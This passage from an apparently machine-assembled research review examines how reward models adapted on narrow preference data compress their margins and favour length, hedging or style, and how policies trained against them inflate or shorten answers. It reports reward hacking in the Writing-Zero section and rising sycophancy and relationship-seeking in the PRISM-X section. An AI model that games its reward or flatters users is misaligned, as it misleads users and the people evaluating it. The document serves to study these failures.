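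Most of this compression happened at the last token. When Puri and Prakash averaged the activations over all of an answer's tokens, the angle in the politeness run fell only from about 29° to 24°. The adapted model may still represent much of the difference between sound and harmful advice, but little of that difference reaches the score.

The harmful runs compressed the scores before reversing them. After 10 of the 63 training steps, or about 160 pairs, sound advice led by 8.3 points in RM-Llama's medical run and 9.1 in its financial run. The model still preferred the harmful answer in only 8.1% and 3.3% of pairs, respectively. By the end, the preference had reversed, and harmful answers were slightly closer to the head's direction than sound ones.

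The early checkpoint is weaker evidence than it looks, because any gradual move from +37 to −3 passes through small positive differences. But the standard deviation had also fallen by more than half by then, which doesn't have to happen in a reversal. The politeness run is better evidence that compression and reversal are separate changes, since it compressed the scores as much as the harmful runs did but left most pairs in the right order. Whether a reversal can happen without compression is still unknown. Puri and Prakash suggest testing this with a penalty that preserves the original margins.

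### Narrow data or a training setting?

Puri and Prakash attribute the compression to narrow fine-tuning itself. Their training loss had a second term, though, which could have caused much of it. Eisenstein and colleagues introduced this term so that they could combine scores from several reward models. It penalises the squared sum of the two scores in each pair:

$$\eta\,\big(r(\text{chosen}) + r(\text{rejected})\big)^2$$

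Puri and Prakash set the penalty weight $\eta$ to 0.01. Both answers in a control pair are sound medical advice, and sound answers in the test set started with scores of about 30. If the control answers did too, each pair began with a penalty of $0.01 \times 60^2 = 36$, while the Bradley-Terry loss on a pair with a margin near zero is about 0.7. The penalty's gradient with respect to each score would be 1.2, which is more than the Bradley-Terry gradient's maximum of 1. Early in the run, training would therefore have mainly pushed the scores of sound answers down toward zero.

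The scores ended up at 0.1 on average. Lowering every score by 30 would have satisfied the penalty and preserved the difference between sound and harmful advice. But the control contained no harmful answers, so nothing in its loss kept that difference at 37 points. In the harmful runs, the Bradley-Terry loss itself also pushed the two scores together, because the labels contradicted the model's strong preference for sound advice.

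This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, and Puri and Prakash report no run without the penalty. Their experiments with ordinary language models give it mixed support. Training Llama on the harmful pairs with DPO, which has no such penalty, increased the angle between sound and harmful answers from 19° to more than 50°. But supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the harmful answers and also has no such penalty, reduced the angle to 8–9°.

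Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* guide, which documents a popular training library, recommends the same penalty weight of 0.01, but the library leaves the penalty off by default. If the penalty caused most of the compression in the politeness run, a team that keeps the default may see much less compression.

### Why benchmark accuracy misses the compression

The harmful runs lowered RM-Llama's overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, surprisingly little. It fell from 83.8% to 78.5% after the medical run and to 79.0% after the financial run, still above the unadapted RM-Qwen's 77.9%. The spread of RM-Llama's scores on the benchmark shrank three- to sixfold in all three LoRA runs, including the politeness run. It shrank two- to fourfold in RM-Qwen, and roughly five- to sevenfold when Puri and Prakash updated all of RM-Llama's weights. They report benchmark accuracy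 only for the harmful runs, so it is unclear how many points the politeness run lost.

On most of its questions, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward model the point if it scores the one correct answer above all three wrong ones, by any margin. Suppose the correct answer scores 30 and the others 12, 6 and −6. If every score shrinks sixfold, to 5, 2, 1 and −1, the model still gets the point.

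The benchmark's "Ties" questions, which have several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow, do measure the size of the differences. Malik and colleagues check that every correct answer beats every wrong one, and they compare the lead of correct answers over wrong ones with the spread among the correct answers. If the correct answers score between 10 and 12 and the best wrong answer scores 4, the lead of 6 exceeds the spread of 2. Dividing every score by six reduces the lead to 1 and the spread to 0.33, so the reward model still passes. RM-Llama's score on these questions even rose in the harmful runs, by 0.8 and 2.6 points.

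A benchmark can detect compression only if the compression changes the order of answers that the benchmark compares. RewardBench 2's safety questions, for example, mostly test whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, and do not test whether a reassuring answer about a child's first seizure leaves out the need to see a doctor.

Small margins also leave less room for later errors. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that moderate estimation errors reverse fewer pairs when the true scores are further apart. In its experiments, spreading the scores out without changing their order made the ranking easier to learn, especially from small samples. Scores that vary too little can also make policy training very slow, even when the reward model is perfectly accurate, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward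 Model a Good Teacher?*

### What smaller margins could do to style

Compression could make length and tone decide more comparisons even if their effect on each score stays the same. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) treats a score as the sum of an answer's quality and a bias that depends on a feature such as length. Suppose a reward model gives a wordy answer 4 extra points. If sound advice earns 37 points more than harmful advice, a concise sound answer beats a wordy harmful one by 33, but if that gap shrinks to 3, the wordy harmful answer wins by 1. Style would decide even more of the comparisons between safe answers, which differ less in substance to begin with.

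This is an inference, and it depends on the bonus for style shrinking less than the bonus for substance. If both shrink twelvefold, the wordy answer's 4 points become 0.33 and the sound answer still scores higher. The style bonus probably shrinks somewhat, because the angle between two answers reflects all the differences between them, including tone.

The best evidence on this point comes from hedging. On the test pairs, the correlation between the difference in hedging words and the difference in RM-Llama's scores rose from 0.07 to 0.26 after the politeness run. Multiplying each correlation by the standard deviation of the score differences puts the effect at about 0.9 points before the run and 0.6 after. By this estimate, the effect of hedging shrank by a little over a third, while the advantage of sound advice shrank by more than 90%. The estimate is crude because these are rank correlations.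 The politer answers in training also contained more hedging, so the run may have taught the model to reward hedging as well as compressing its other preferences.

Hedging could also explain some of the mistakes. The harmful test answers averaged 3.4 hedging words and the sound ones 2.6, so a reward model that had learned to favour hedging would lean towards the harmful answers. Puri and Prakash suggest this as a possible cause of the 9.5%.

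Earlier work on the unadapted models suggests that style and substance could shrink by different amounts. *One Bias After Another* tested the same two Skywork models and found that a single direction in the final layer's activation at the last token captured much of their length bias, and a second direction captured much of their bias against hedging. Removing either direction barely changed average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five reward models in the study. Style therefore seems partly separable from substance at the same token where Puri and Prakash found the compression.

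When two answers are close in quality, language models acting as judges tend to favor the longer one, as the inference would predict. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, when a judge picked a winner between two answers that human annotators had rated as tied, it chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. However, these judges are not adapted reward models, and the near-ties came from answers of similar quality rather than from compressed scores.

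The main gap in the evidence concerns length. Puri and Prakash report that the original RM-Llama's scores had a 0.34 correlation with length on preference pairs, but they give no figure for the adapted model. They also did not train a policy, so it is unknown whether one trained against the politeness model would write longer or more effusive answers.

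## In which domains has narrow preference data produced longer or more mannered answers?

Training on preferences from one domain, or for one style, has changed how models write in at least four settings: creative writing, personal chat, questions about medical images, and one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Creative and chat answers got longer, medical answers got shorter, and ChatGPT started mentioning goblins. None of the five documented cases fine-tuned a general reward model on a few thousand pairs, so they are only indirect evidence about adapted reward models. Two of them trained the policy directly on the pairs with DPO, so there was no separate reward model to inspect.

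### Creative writing: a reward model that picks the longer story

For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt and vote for the ones they like. Each pair holds two stories for the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as chosen. They removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, under 50 words or over 2,048 tokens, and dropped pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. They also required the chosen story to be the later of the two, because an earlier post has had longer to collect votes.

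After these steps, the chosen story was still the longer one in 65.25% of pairs. In the Bradley-Terry example with the pharmacists, that share would give length a weight of 0.63. To remove the imbalance, Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 buckets by difference in length and discarded pairs until longer and shorter chosen stories were equally common at each size of difference. Suppose the chosen story is about 200 words longer in 500 pairs and about 200 words shorter in 300. They would discard 200 of the 500. Matching at each size of difference is stricter than matching only the total number of pairs in each direction. If half the chosen stories were 400 words longer than the rejected ones and the other half were 10 words shorter, the totals would match, but the data would still reward length.

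After filtering, the training set has 43,827 pairs and the test set has 2,480. A Llama-based reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the filtered pairs, agreed with Reddit's voters on 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general language model that Fein and colleagues tried as a judge, reached 73%. When they trained a reward model without the length filter, its accuracy levelled off at 70%, and in most pairs it strongly preferred the longer story.

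The eight-point gap between 70% and 78% is not all due to the length filter, because the 70% comes from a smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, trained on 1.03 million pairs that had also skipped some of the other filters. Posting order was another confound in the data. A reward model trained on a third set of 395,000 pairs, which ignored posting order, levelled off at 65%.

A reward model that only counted words would score 50% on a test set balanced for length, so the unfiltered model must have learned something about stories besides length. At 70% accuracy, it can have picked the longer story in at most 80% of pairs, which would require it to be right every time the longer story had won and 40% of the time when the shorter one had. On unfiltered Reddit pairs, counting words alone would score about 65%, so a team that tested on them would mistake the length preference for skill.

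Fein and colleagues did not train a policy against either reward model, but they did have GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the 8-billion-parameter reward model to find the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the top-scoring story 57% of the time and the bottom-scoring one 41% of the time. This is weak evidence that the filtered model gives better stories higher scores in new text. They did not run this trial with the length-biased model, so nobody knows whether its top-scoring stories would have been longer or worse. The training set is also much larger than the few hundred or few thousand pairs a typical team collects.

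### Creative writing: a policy that explains itself

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) used mostly Chinese-language data. They trained one of their policies from Qwen3-32B-Base, a 32-billion-parameter language model with no instruction training, against an ordinary reward model that gives a single score. That reward model had learned from about 200,000 in-house preference pairs, of which 30,000 concerned writing.

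A second policy was trained against a generative reward model, a language model that reads two answers side by side, sets out criteria for the task, writes a critique and then scores each answer from 0 to 10. The table compares the two policies with a third model, which had only supervised training on example answers.

| | Mean answer length | Mean length of self-explanation | WritingBench score | In-house test score |
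|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained against the ordinary reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Policy trained against the generative reward model | 1,292 | 58 | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Supervised training only | 1,251 | 125 | 8.56 | 3.31 |

Jia and colleagues do not give a unit for the lengths, which could be characters or tokens, so the ratios are more useful than the totals. The first policy's answers were 45% longer than the second's. Self-explanation, meaning text about how well the answer meets the request, made up 22% of the first policy's output and about 4% of the second's. If the totals include this text, it accounts for 359 of the 580 extra units, and the first policy's answers would still be 18% longer without it.

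In one printed example, a user asks for a text message that uses food metaphors to comfort a friend who has just been through a breakup. A policy trained against the ordinary reward model writes the message, then analyses its own metaphors and adds that the result strikes the right balance between empathy and respect for boundaries. A policy trained against the generative reward model writes only the message. Both policies had supervised training first.

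The longer answers were probably worse. The in-house score, which comes from a separate reward model that Jia and colleagues say agrees well with human evaluation, is a full point lower for the first policy than for the second. On WritingBench, a public benchmark, the first policy scores higher. Jia and colleagues attribute that ranking to reward hacking, because they saw the first policy's answers become largely unreadable early in training. This also makes the length figures harder to interpret, since some of the extra length may be garbled text rather than padding.

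The ordinary reward model was more accurate than the generative one on fixed test pairs. It got 64.7% right on cultural and creative writing, compared with 57.5%, and 62.8% on everyday writing such as text messages, compared with 54.8%. A team choosing between them by accuracy would have picked the one that led to the longer, worse answers.

The training algorithm changed along with the reward model, so the comparison does not isolate the reward model's effect. The first policy was trained with GRPO, and the second with a variant that picks one answer from each group at random, then gives every answer +1 if it beats that one and −1 if it does not. GRPO's per-token averaging, described earlier, may have lengthened the first policy's answers by itself. Jia and colleagues also inferred the ordinary reward model's length bias from the policy's answers rather than measuring it on answers of equal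 quality.

The training data probably don't explain the difference. Jia and colleagues used the ordinary reward model to select the generative model's training pairs, keeping about 10,000 writing pairs in which the chosen answer had a high score and a large margin over the rejected one. If the ordinary model favoured length, the selected pairs probably did too, yet the second policy stayed fairly concise. Comparing two answers directly may make padding easier to recognise, or the new algorithm may have limited length.

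Human judges compared only the policies that had supervised training first. They did not compare the policies that started from the base model, which provide the clearest figures for inflation. On 166 prompts, the judges preferred the policy trained against the generative reward model 28 times and the other policy 18 times, and rated the remaining 120 pairs as equal. If the two policies were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time.

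### Personal preferences: longer and warmer answers

People may want longer answers. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) could test this in *PRISM-X* because they went back to people whose preferences had trained the models. The original 1,500 participants had rated answers for PRISM, one of the two datasets that Verhoeven and colleagues studied. About two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, talked with four models without knowing which was which.

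The Base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A pooled model was that same model trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences. A personalised model used a version of DPO that also learns a short code for each user, equivalent to ten tokens of input. For the fourth model, Kirk and colleagues described the user in the prompt of an unmodified Llama, with either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. DPO training was light, with one pass through the data and rank-8 LoRA adapters.

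The two DPO models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for Base and 262 for the prompted model. All four models had instructions to keep to about 50 words, or roughly 300 characters in English, and the original PRISM answers came from models with a similar limit. Base was close to the limit, while the DPO models exceeded it by almost a fifth. Over a whole conversation, the DPO models wrote an average of 297 more characters than the other two.

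Participants preferred the DPO models, but much of that preference disappeared when Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. In the table, an odds ratio of 1.31 means the odds of a participant choosing the model were 31% higher than for Base.

| Advantage over Base | Pooled model | Pooled, adjusted for length | Personalised model | Personalised, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, favourite first answer | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
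| Odds ratio, ranked first after the conversation | 1.60 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Points on a 100-point rating | 4.33 | 2.54 | 5.78 | 3.26 |

For the first answer, length explains nearly all of the pooled model's advantage. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a participant choosing an answer. At that rate, the DPO models' extra 49 characters alone would multiply the odds by about 1.25. In ratings given after a full conversation, adjusting for length removes a little over 40% of the advantage for both models.

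The statistical control for length may overcorrect, because a longer answer can contain more of what the user needs, and the control removes that benefit along with the padding. GPT-5.4 rated the DPO models' answers 0.46 points more specific on a 10-point scale. Specificity predicted participants' ratings better than any other trait, even at equal length.

Other changes were less obviously useful. On the same scale, sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) rose by 0.50 points, and relationship-seeking, in which the model presents itself as a companion, rose by 0.63. Both were associated with higher ratings when length was equal. The increases also appeared in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a topic PRISM had not covered. There, the DPO models scored about 0.4 points higher on sycophancy and about 0.6 higher on relationship-seeking.

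Whether this counts as stylistic inflation depends on whether participants' ratings are a good measure of quality. By that measure the answers improved, since participants liked them. Kirk and colleagues worry that flattery that pleases someone for a few minutes may serve them badly over months of use, but their experiment did not follow anyone for that long.

The results do not show that narrower data make inflation worse. The model personalised to individual users wrote first answers about as long as the pooled model's. PRISM is also not a small dataset, with more than 68,000 ratings. The study did not use a separate reward model, so it can't show how one trained on the same preferences would score long answers.

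Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, and it preferred longer answers about as strongly as the real participants did. Using simulated participants instead would therefore not have exposed the problem either.

### Medicine: answers that became shorter

In medicine, DPO had the opposite effect on length. In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about medical images such as X-rays and MRI scans. They examined a common way to avoid paying experts for comparisons, which is to treat the data set's reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected.

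The two answers then differ in style as well as accuracy. Medical references are often short and structured, while language models tend to explain. When Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues trained a model on such pairs, its answers became shorter, closer to the length of the references, but no more medically accurate. The model also got better at distinguishing chosen answers from rejected ones. This is expected from the earlier argument about authorship, since the writer's style is enough to identify the chosen answer.

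To find out how much the mismatch matters, they also built pairs in which both answers had the same style and differed only in their medical content. Both answers either followed the short style of the references or kept the model's own style, with a minimal edit to correct or introduce an error. The table gives the percentage of answers from HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, that GPT-4o-mini judged correct on two sets of questions, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Closed questions have yes-or-no answers or fixed options, and open questions have free-form answers.

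| Training pairs | SLAKE, closed | SLAKE, open | VQA-RAD, closed | VQA-RAD, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.3 | 47.5 | 68.6 | 40.5 |
| Short reference against the model's own answer | 73.6 | 47.8 | 70.9 | 38.9 |
| Both in the short reference style | 80.8 | 52.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |
| Both in the model's own style | 79.4 | 55.4 | 71.7 | 39.5 |

Training with mismatched styles added two or three points on closed questions and almost nothing on open ones. Training with matched styles added nine or ten points on SLAKE's closed questions and five to eight on its open ones. On VQA-RAD, however, pairs in the model's own style did little better than mismatched pairs, and the short style did best on both kinds of question. The problem was therefore the mismatch rather than brevity itself, because the mismatch gave the model an easier way to satisfy the loss than learning to read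 the images.

Some printed examples show how much DPO can shorten answers. One question asks whether the costophrenic angles, where the diaphragm meets the ribs, are preserved in a chest X-ray. The original model correctly answers yes and explains in 44 words what that means. The DPO-trained model answers only "No", which is wrong. On another X-ray, the original model wrongly reports lung consolidation in a long paragraph, and the DPO-trained model correctly answers "No", again without any reasoning for a doctor to check.

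Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues also took correct X-ray reports and checked which of three trained models had raised the probability of the medical terms most, relative to the original model. The DPO-trained model had done so for 14% of reports, well below the 33% expected by chance. For the non-medical words, the figure was 36%. The other two models used methods designed to focus on clinical content, one of them the paper's own, so the test shows where DPO falls short of those methods. It does not measure length or style directly.

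The study covers models that read images and has no separate reward model. Its findings probably apply to reward models too, because the Bradley-Terry loss has the same weakness when style reveals which answer was preferred. Checking only whether answers get longer would miss a learned preference for short ones.

### A ChatGPT personality: more goblins

A reward can also favour something as narrow as a single word. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to use playful language and show enthusiasm for knowledge. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a reward meant to encourage that style, but it turned out to favour metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI traced the problem in its 2026 post *Where the goblins came from*.

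The first sign came after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI looked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, according to passages of the post quoted in The Indian Express' *ChatGPT's goblin problem*. A later analysis found that the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in all other responses.

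OpenAI then audited the reward by comparing the scores of outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those of outputs to the same problem that did not. Across the audited data sets, the outputs with creatures tended to score higher, according to a passage of the post quoted in The Indian Express. This is good evidence that the reward encouraged the habit, but it doesn't show that the words alone raised the scores. Outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. A stricter test would replace the goblin with an ordinary noun and score the otherwise unchanged text again.

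As creature words became more common in responses with the Nerdy personality prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it, according to Eastern Eye's *What caused ChatGPT to start using goblin references in its responses?*. Both come from the same weights, so a change rewarded under one prompt can alter the answers to others. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* also describes a feedback loop in training. The reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs later served as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model use the words even more.

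OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI eventually instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other animals unless they were clearly relevant, as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports.

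This reward was built for one style, but it may not have been fitted to a small set of preference pairs. It could equally have come from a language model given written instructions to look for playfulness. The case shows that a reward with a narrow purpose can have wide effects on a policy, but not how much data it takes to produce such a reward.

### Biased rewards, changed policies, or both?

The cases document different parts of the process.

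| Case | Evidence of a biased reward | Evidence of a changed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues, stories | Yes: without length filtering, the reward model usually picked the longer story | None |
| Jia and colleagues, creative writing | Indirect: inferred from the policy | Yes: longer answers with more self-explanation |
| Kirk and colleagues, personal chat | None: no separate reward model | Yes: longer, more flattering and more specific answers |
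| Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues, medical images | Indirect: DPO separated the pairs better without a gain in medical accuracy | Yes, but towards shorter answers |
| OpenAI, Nerdy personality | Yes: outputs with creature words tended to score higher | Yes: more creature words, even without the Nerdy prompt |

The story data show a biased reward model, but no policy was trained with it. The creative-writing, chat and medical studies show a changed policy, though in the medical study the answers became shorter. Only the goblin case has direct evidence of both a biased reward model and a changed policy, and it concerns word choice rather than length.

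Among preference pairs, the PRISM data come closest to connecting reward models' reliance on length with longer answers from policies. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models relied too much on length after training on PRISM, and Kirk and colleagues' policies wrote longer answers after training on the same collection. But those policies learned through DPO, so their training didn't use the reward models' scores.

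## Why does optimising against a biased reward model make the policy worse?

A length bias that is barely visible on preference pairs can greatly lengthen a policy's answers. Suppose a reward model adds 0.001 points per token regardless of quality. Between two equally good answers, 100 extra tokens raise the longer one's predicted chance of winning from 50% to only 52.5%. Yet a policy trained against that reward model could write answers 200 tokens longer on average. Longer answers contain more claims that can be wrong, and training that adds length does less to improve the content. The arithmetic holds for any reward model, but the relevant experiments used general reward models, reward models trained from scratch or other automatic scorers. Applying their results to a reward model adapted on narrow data is therefore an inference.

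### A small bonus for length under a KL penalty

The best policy under the KL-penalised objective reweights the reference model's answers by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose the lengths of the reference model's answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 300 tokens and a standard deviation of 100. Let the score be $r = q + aL$, where $L$ is the length, $a = 0.001$ is the bonus per token, and $q$ is the part of the score that reflects quality and is unrelated to length. The factor $\exp(q/\beta)$ then affects which answers of a given length the policy favours, but not how common each length is. The lengths under the best policy follow

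$$p^*(L) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(L-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{aL}{\beta}\right)$$

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a higher mean. With $\beta = 0.05$, the new mean is

$$\mu + \frac{a\sigma^2}{\beta} = 300 + \frac{0.001 \times 10{,}000}{0.05} = 500$$

Halving $\beta$ to 0.025 or doubling the bonus doubles the rise from 200 tokens to 400. The rise also depends on how much the answers to a single prompt vary in length. If the standard deviation of their lengths were 50 tokens instead of 100, the mean would rise by only 50 tokens rather than 200.

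The KL penalty slows this growth but doesn't prevent it. Moving the mean by two standard deviations produces a KL divergence of 2, which lowers the objective by 0.1 points when $\beta = 0.05$. The 200 extra tokens raise the reward by 0.2 points, so the objective still increases by 0.1 points.

Answers from the pharmacists' assistant grew from 180 words to 320. If the lengths of its answers to the same question had a standard deviation of 60 words, a bonus of about 0.002 points per word would explain the whole increase at $\beta = 0.05$. Real lengths tend to have a longer right tail than a normal distribution, so the same bonus would produce a larger rise. But the reward model may stop adding points beyond the lengths in its training data, and a short run may end before the policy gets near the optimum. Either would make the rise smaller.

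*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a more general result. Under weak optimisation, the average of any measurable property of the answers changes by about that property's covariance with the score under the reference model, divided by $\beta$. (The paper's $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.) In the example, the covariance between length and score is 10, and dividing it by 0.05 gives 200 tokens again. The formula also covers reward models with no length bias. If better answers tend to be longer, length and score are correlated, and the policy's answers get longer as they improve.

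The same reweighting produces stylistic inflation. Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers open by praising the question, and the reward model gives such openings 0.1 extra points. At $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of praise rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, so 45% of answers open with it. At $\beta = 0.025$, 86% do. A habit found in one answer in 10,000 would still appear in fewer than one in 1,000 at $\beta = 0.05$. Shapira and colleagues also find that behaviour shifts little when the reference model almost always or almost never shows it. They add that, under strong optimisation, a habit that lowers the average score can still spread if a few answers that show it score extremely high.

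Singhal and colleagues' 2023 experiments allow a rough check of the role of $\beta$. They trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. They tripled the KL weight from 0.04 to 0.12, which the formula predicts would cut growth in length to a third. On WebGPT, growth fell much further, from 130 tokens to 20. On Stack it fell only from 54 to 47, perhaps because answers there were already close to the length limit, and on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. The formula gives the right direction in two of the three cases, but it predicts the size of the change poorly in a short PPO run.

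### The same drift without training

Best-of-N sampling can lengthen answers without changing the policy's weights. If length and score are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the kept answer is on average longer than the mean by $\rho$ times the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, measured in standard deviations of length. For $N = 16$ that maximum is about 1.77, so a correlation of 0.5 makes the kept answer about 0.88 standard deviations longer, or 88 tokens in the example above.

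Each additional sample increases length by less. At the same correlation, length increases by 0.51 standard deviations for $N = 4$ and 1.17 for $N = 64$. A stronger correlation matters more. At 0.72, the correlation for the reward model Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT, the best of 16 answers would be 1.27 standard deviations longer.

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, so dividing every score by 12 would not change which answer it selects. An exact formula in Shapira and colleagues' paper depends on each answer's rank among the reference model's answers, not on its score.

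### What happens when the scores shrink?

Reinforcement learning with a fixed KL weight $\beta$ depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing them all by 12 has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 12, and would cut the 200-token rise to 17. This might suggest that a biased reward model does less harm when narrow adaptation compresses its margins.

GRPO removes that protection because it divides each score by the standard deviation of its group. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that with large groups, GRPO's update points in the same direction as the ordinary policy gradient but is divided by the spread of the rewards. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, GRPO therefore behaves roughly as if the weight were $\beta$ times that spread. When the scores shrink twelvefold, this effective weight shrinks twelvefold too, and the two changes cancel out.

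Compression does more damage if it shrinks the reward for quality more than the reward for length. Suppose that, among the answers to one prompt, differences in quality contribute a standard deviation of 0.30 to the score, and differences in length independently contribute a standard deviation of 0.10.

| | Original scores | Everything shrinks twelvefold | Only quality shrinks twelvefold |
|---|---|---|---|
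| Spread due to quality | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Spread due to length | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| Growth in length with $\beta$ fixed at 0.05 | 200 tokens | 17 tokens | 200 tokens |
| Effect of one standard deviation of quality on the GRPO-normalised score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Effect of one standard deviation of length on the GRPO-normalised score | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.97 |

In the last column, GRPO pushes three times as hard towards length as it did with the original scores, and a quarter as hard towards quality. With a fixed-$\beta$ optimiser, the push towards length would not change.

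Applying this to adapted reward models is an inference. Puri and Prakash's figures for hedging suggest that an adapted model may lie closer to the last column than the middle one, but those figures come from pairs of sound and harmful answers. A competent policy's answers to one prompt mostly differ in smaller ways, and nobody has measured how adaptation changes the spread among them.

There is some direct evidence that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's scores can hurt when the reward model is noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each score as an answer's true value plus random noise. When the answers have similar true values, most of the spread in their scores is noise, and the division scales it up to the same size as a spread caused by real differences in quality.

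They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the division, using a general Bradley-Terry reward model. Without it, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to everyday requests, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. Its win rate on creative-writing prompts rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the error ranges overlap. On mathematics, where a program gave a reward of 0 or 1, the division made little difference.

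Li, Zhang and colleagues did not test for length bias, which could be more harmful than random noise. Noise favours different kinds of answer on different prompts, so its effects partly average out, while length bias favours longer answers every time.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a similar effect in training agents. When every attempt at a task fails, the main reward is the same for all of them, and GRPO scales up a tiny extra reward term until it dominates the update.

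### How much can length achieve by itself?

Singhal and colleagues tested how much a learned reward model contributes beyond length by replacing it with a formula that counts tokens. The reward rises until the answer reaches a target length, then falls. The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language models standing in for human judges then compared each policy's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

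| Average tokens, and win rate against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| Trained on the length reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

The length reward reproduced most of the measured gain on WebGPT and all of it on the other two data sets. A preference for longer answers among the simulated judges is unlikely to be the full explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers (last row) gave longer text than the length-trained policy did, with little or no gain in win rate. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and so pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the length-trained policy's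 win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

They also measured how much of the improvement in learned reward came from better scores at a given length. They sorted answers into 20-token bands by length and compared scores before and after training within each band. Improvement within bands accounted for only 2% of the gain on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is based on limited data, because few answers before and after training had similar lengths. In the run with the higher KL weight, where the lengths overlapped more, the figure was 15%.

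Rewarding length can improve a policy at first and make it worse later. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) rewarded a policy for every extra word, with no target length. They measured quality with a large general reward model that was not used in training. Its scores rose for about the first 1,000 steps and then fell steadily, while the length reward kept increasing. A penalty for repeated phrases delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

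Kim and Seo note that Singhal and colleagues trained for at most 400 steps, so they may have stopped before the decline. The target length may also explain why they saw no decline, since it removed any incentive to exceed it. Either way, a correlation between length and quality among ordinary answers can break down once a policy writes far longer ones.

### What happens when the bias points the other way?

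The experiment that most directly varied how much a reward depends on length was in mathematics. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model against a frozen critic, a network that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. The critic was trained on about 563,000 solutions checked by a program, rather than on preference pairs.

The critic's raw scores favoured short solutions. Among solutions to the same problem that were all correct or all incorrect, length and score had a correlation of −0.43. When the researchers used the raw score of an earlier critic as the reward, the policy shortened its solutions by 73% within 100 steps and its accuracy fell by 17 points. The gap between its average score and its actual success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70.

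Li, Li and colleagues then subtracted a length correction from the score and varied its strength. They measured strength by comparing the spread of the correction with the gap in score between correct and incorrect solutions. The policy started with 21.2% accuracy on the AIME 2026 mathematics exam and was trained without a KL penalty.

| Strength of the length correction | Change in solution length | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
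|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

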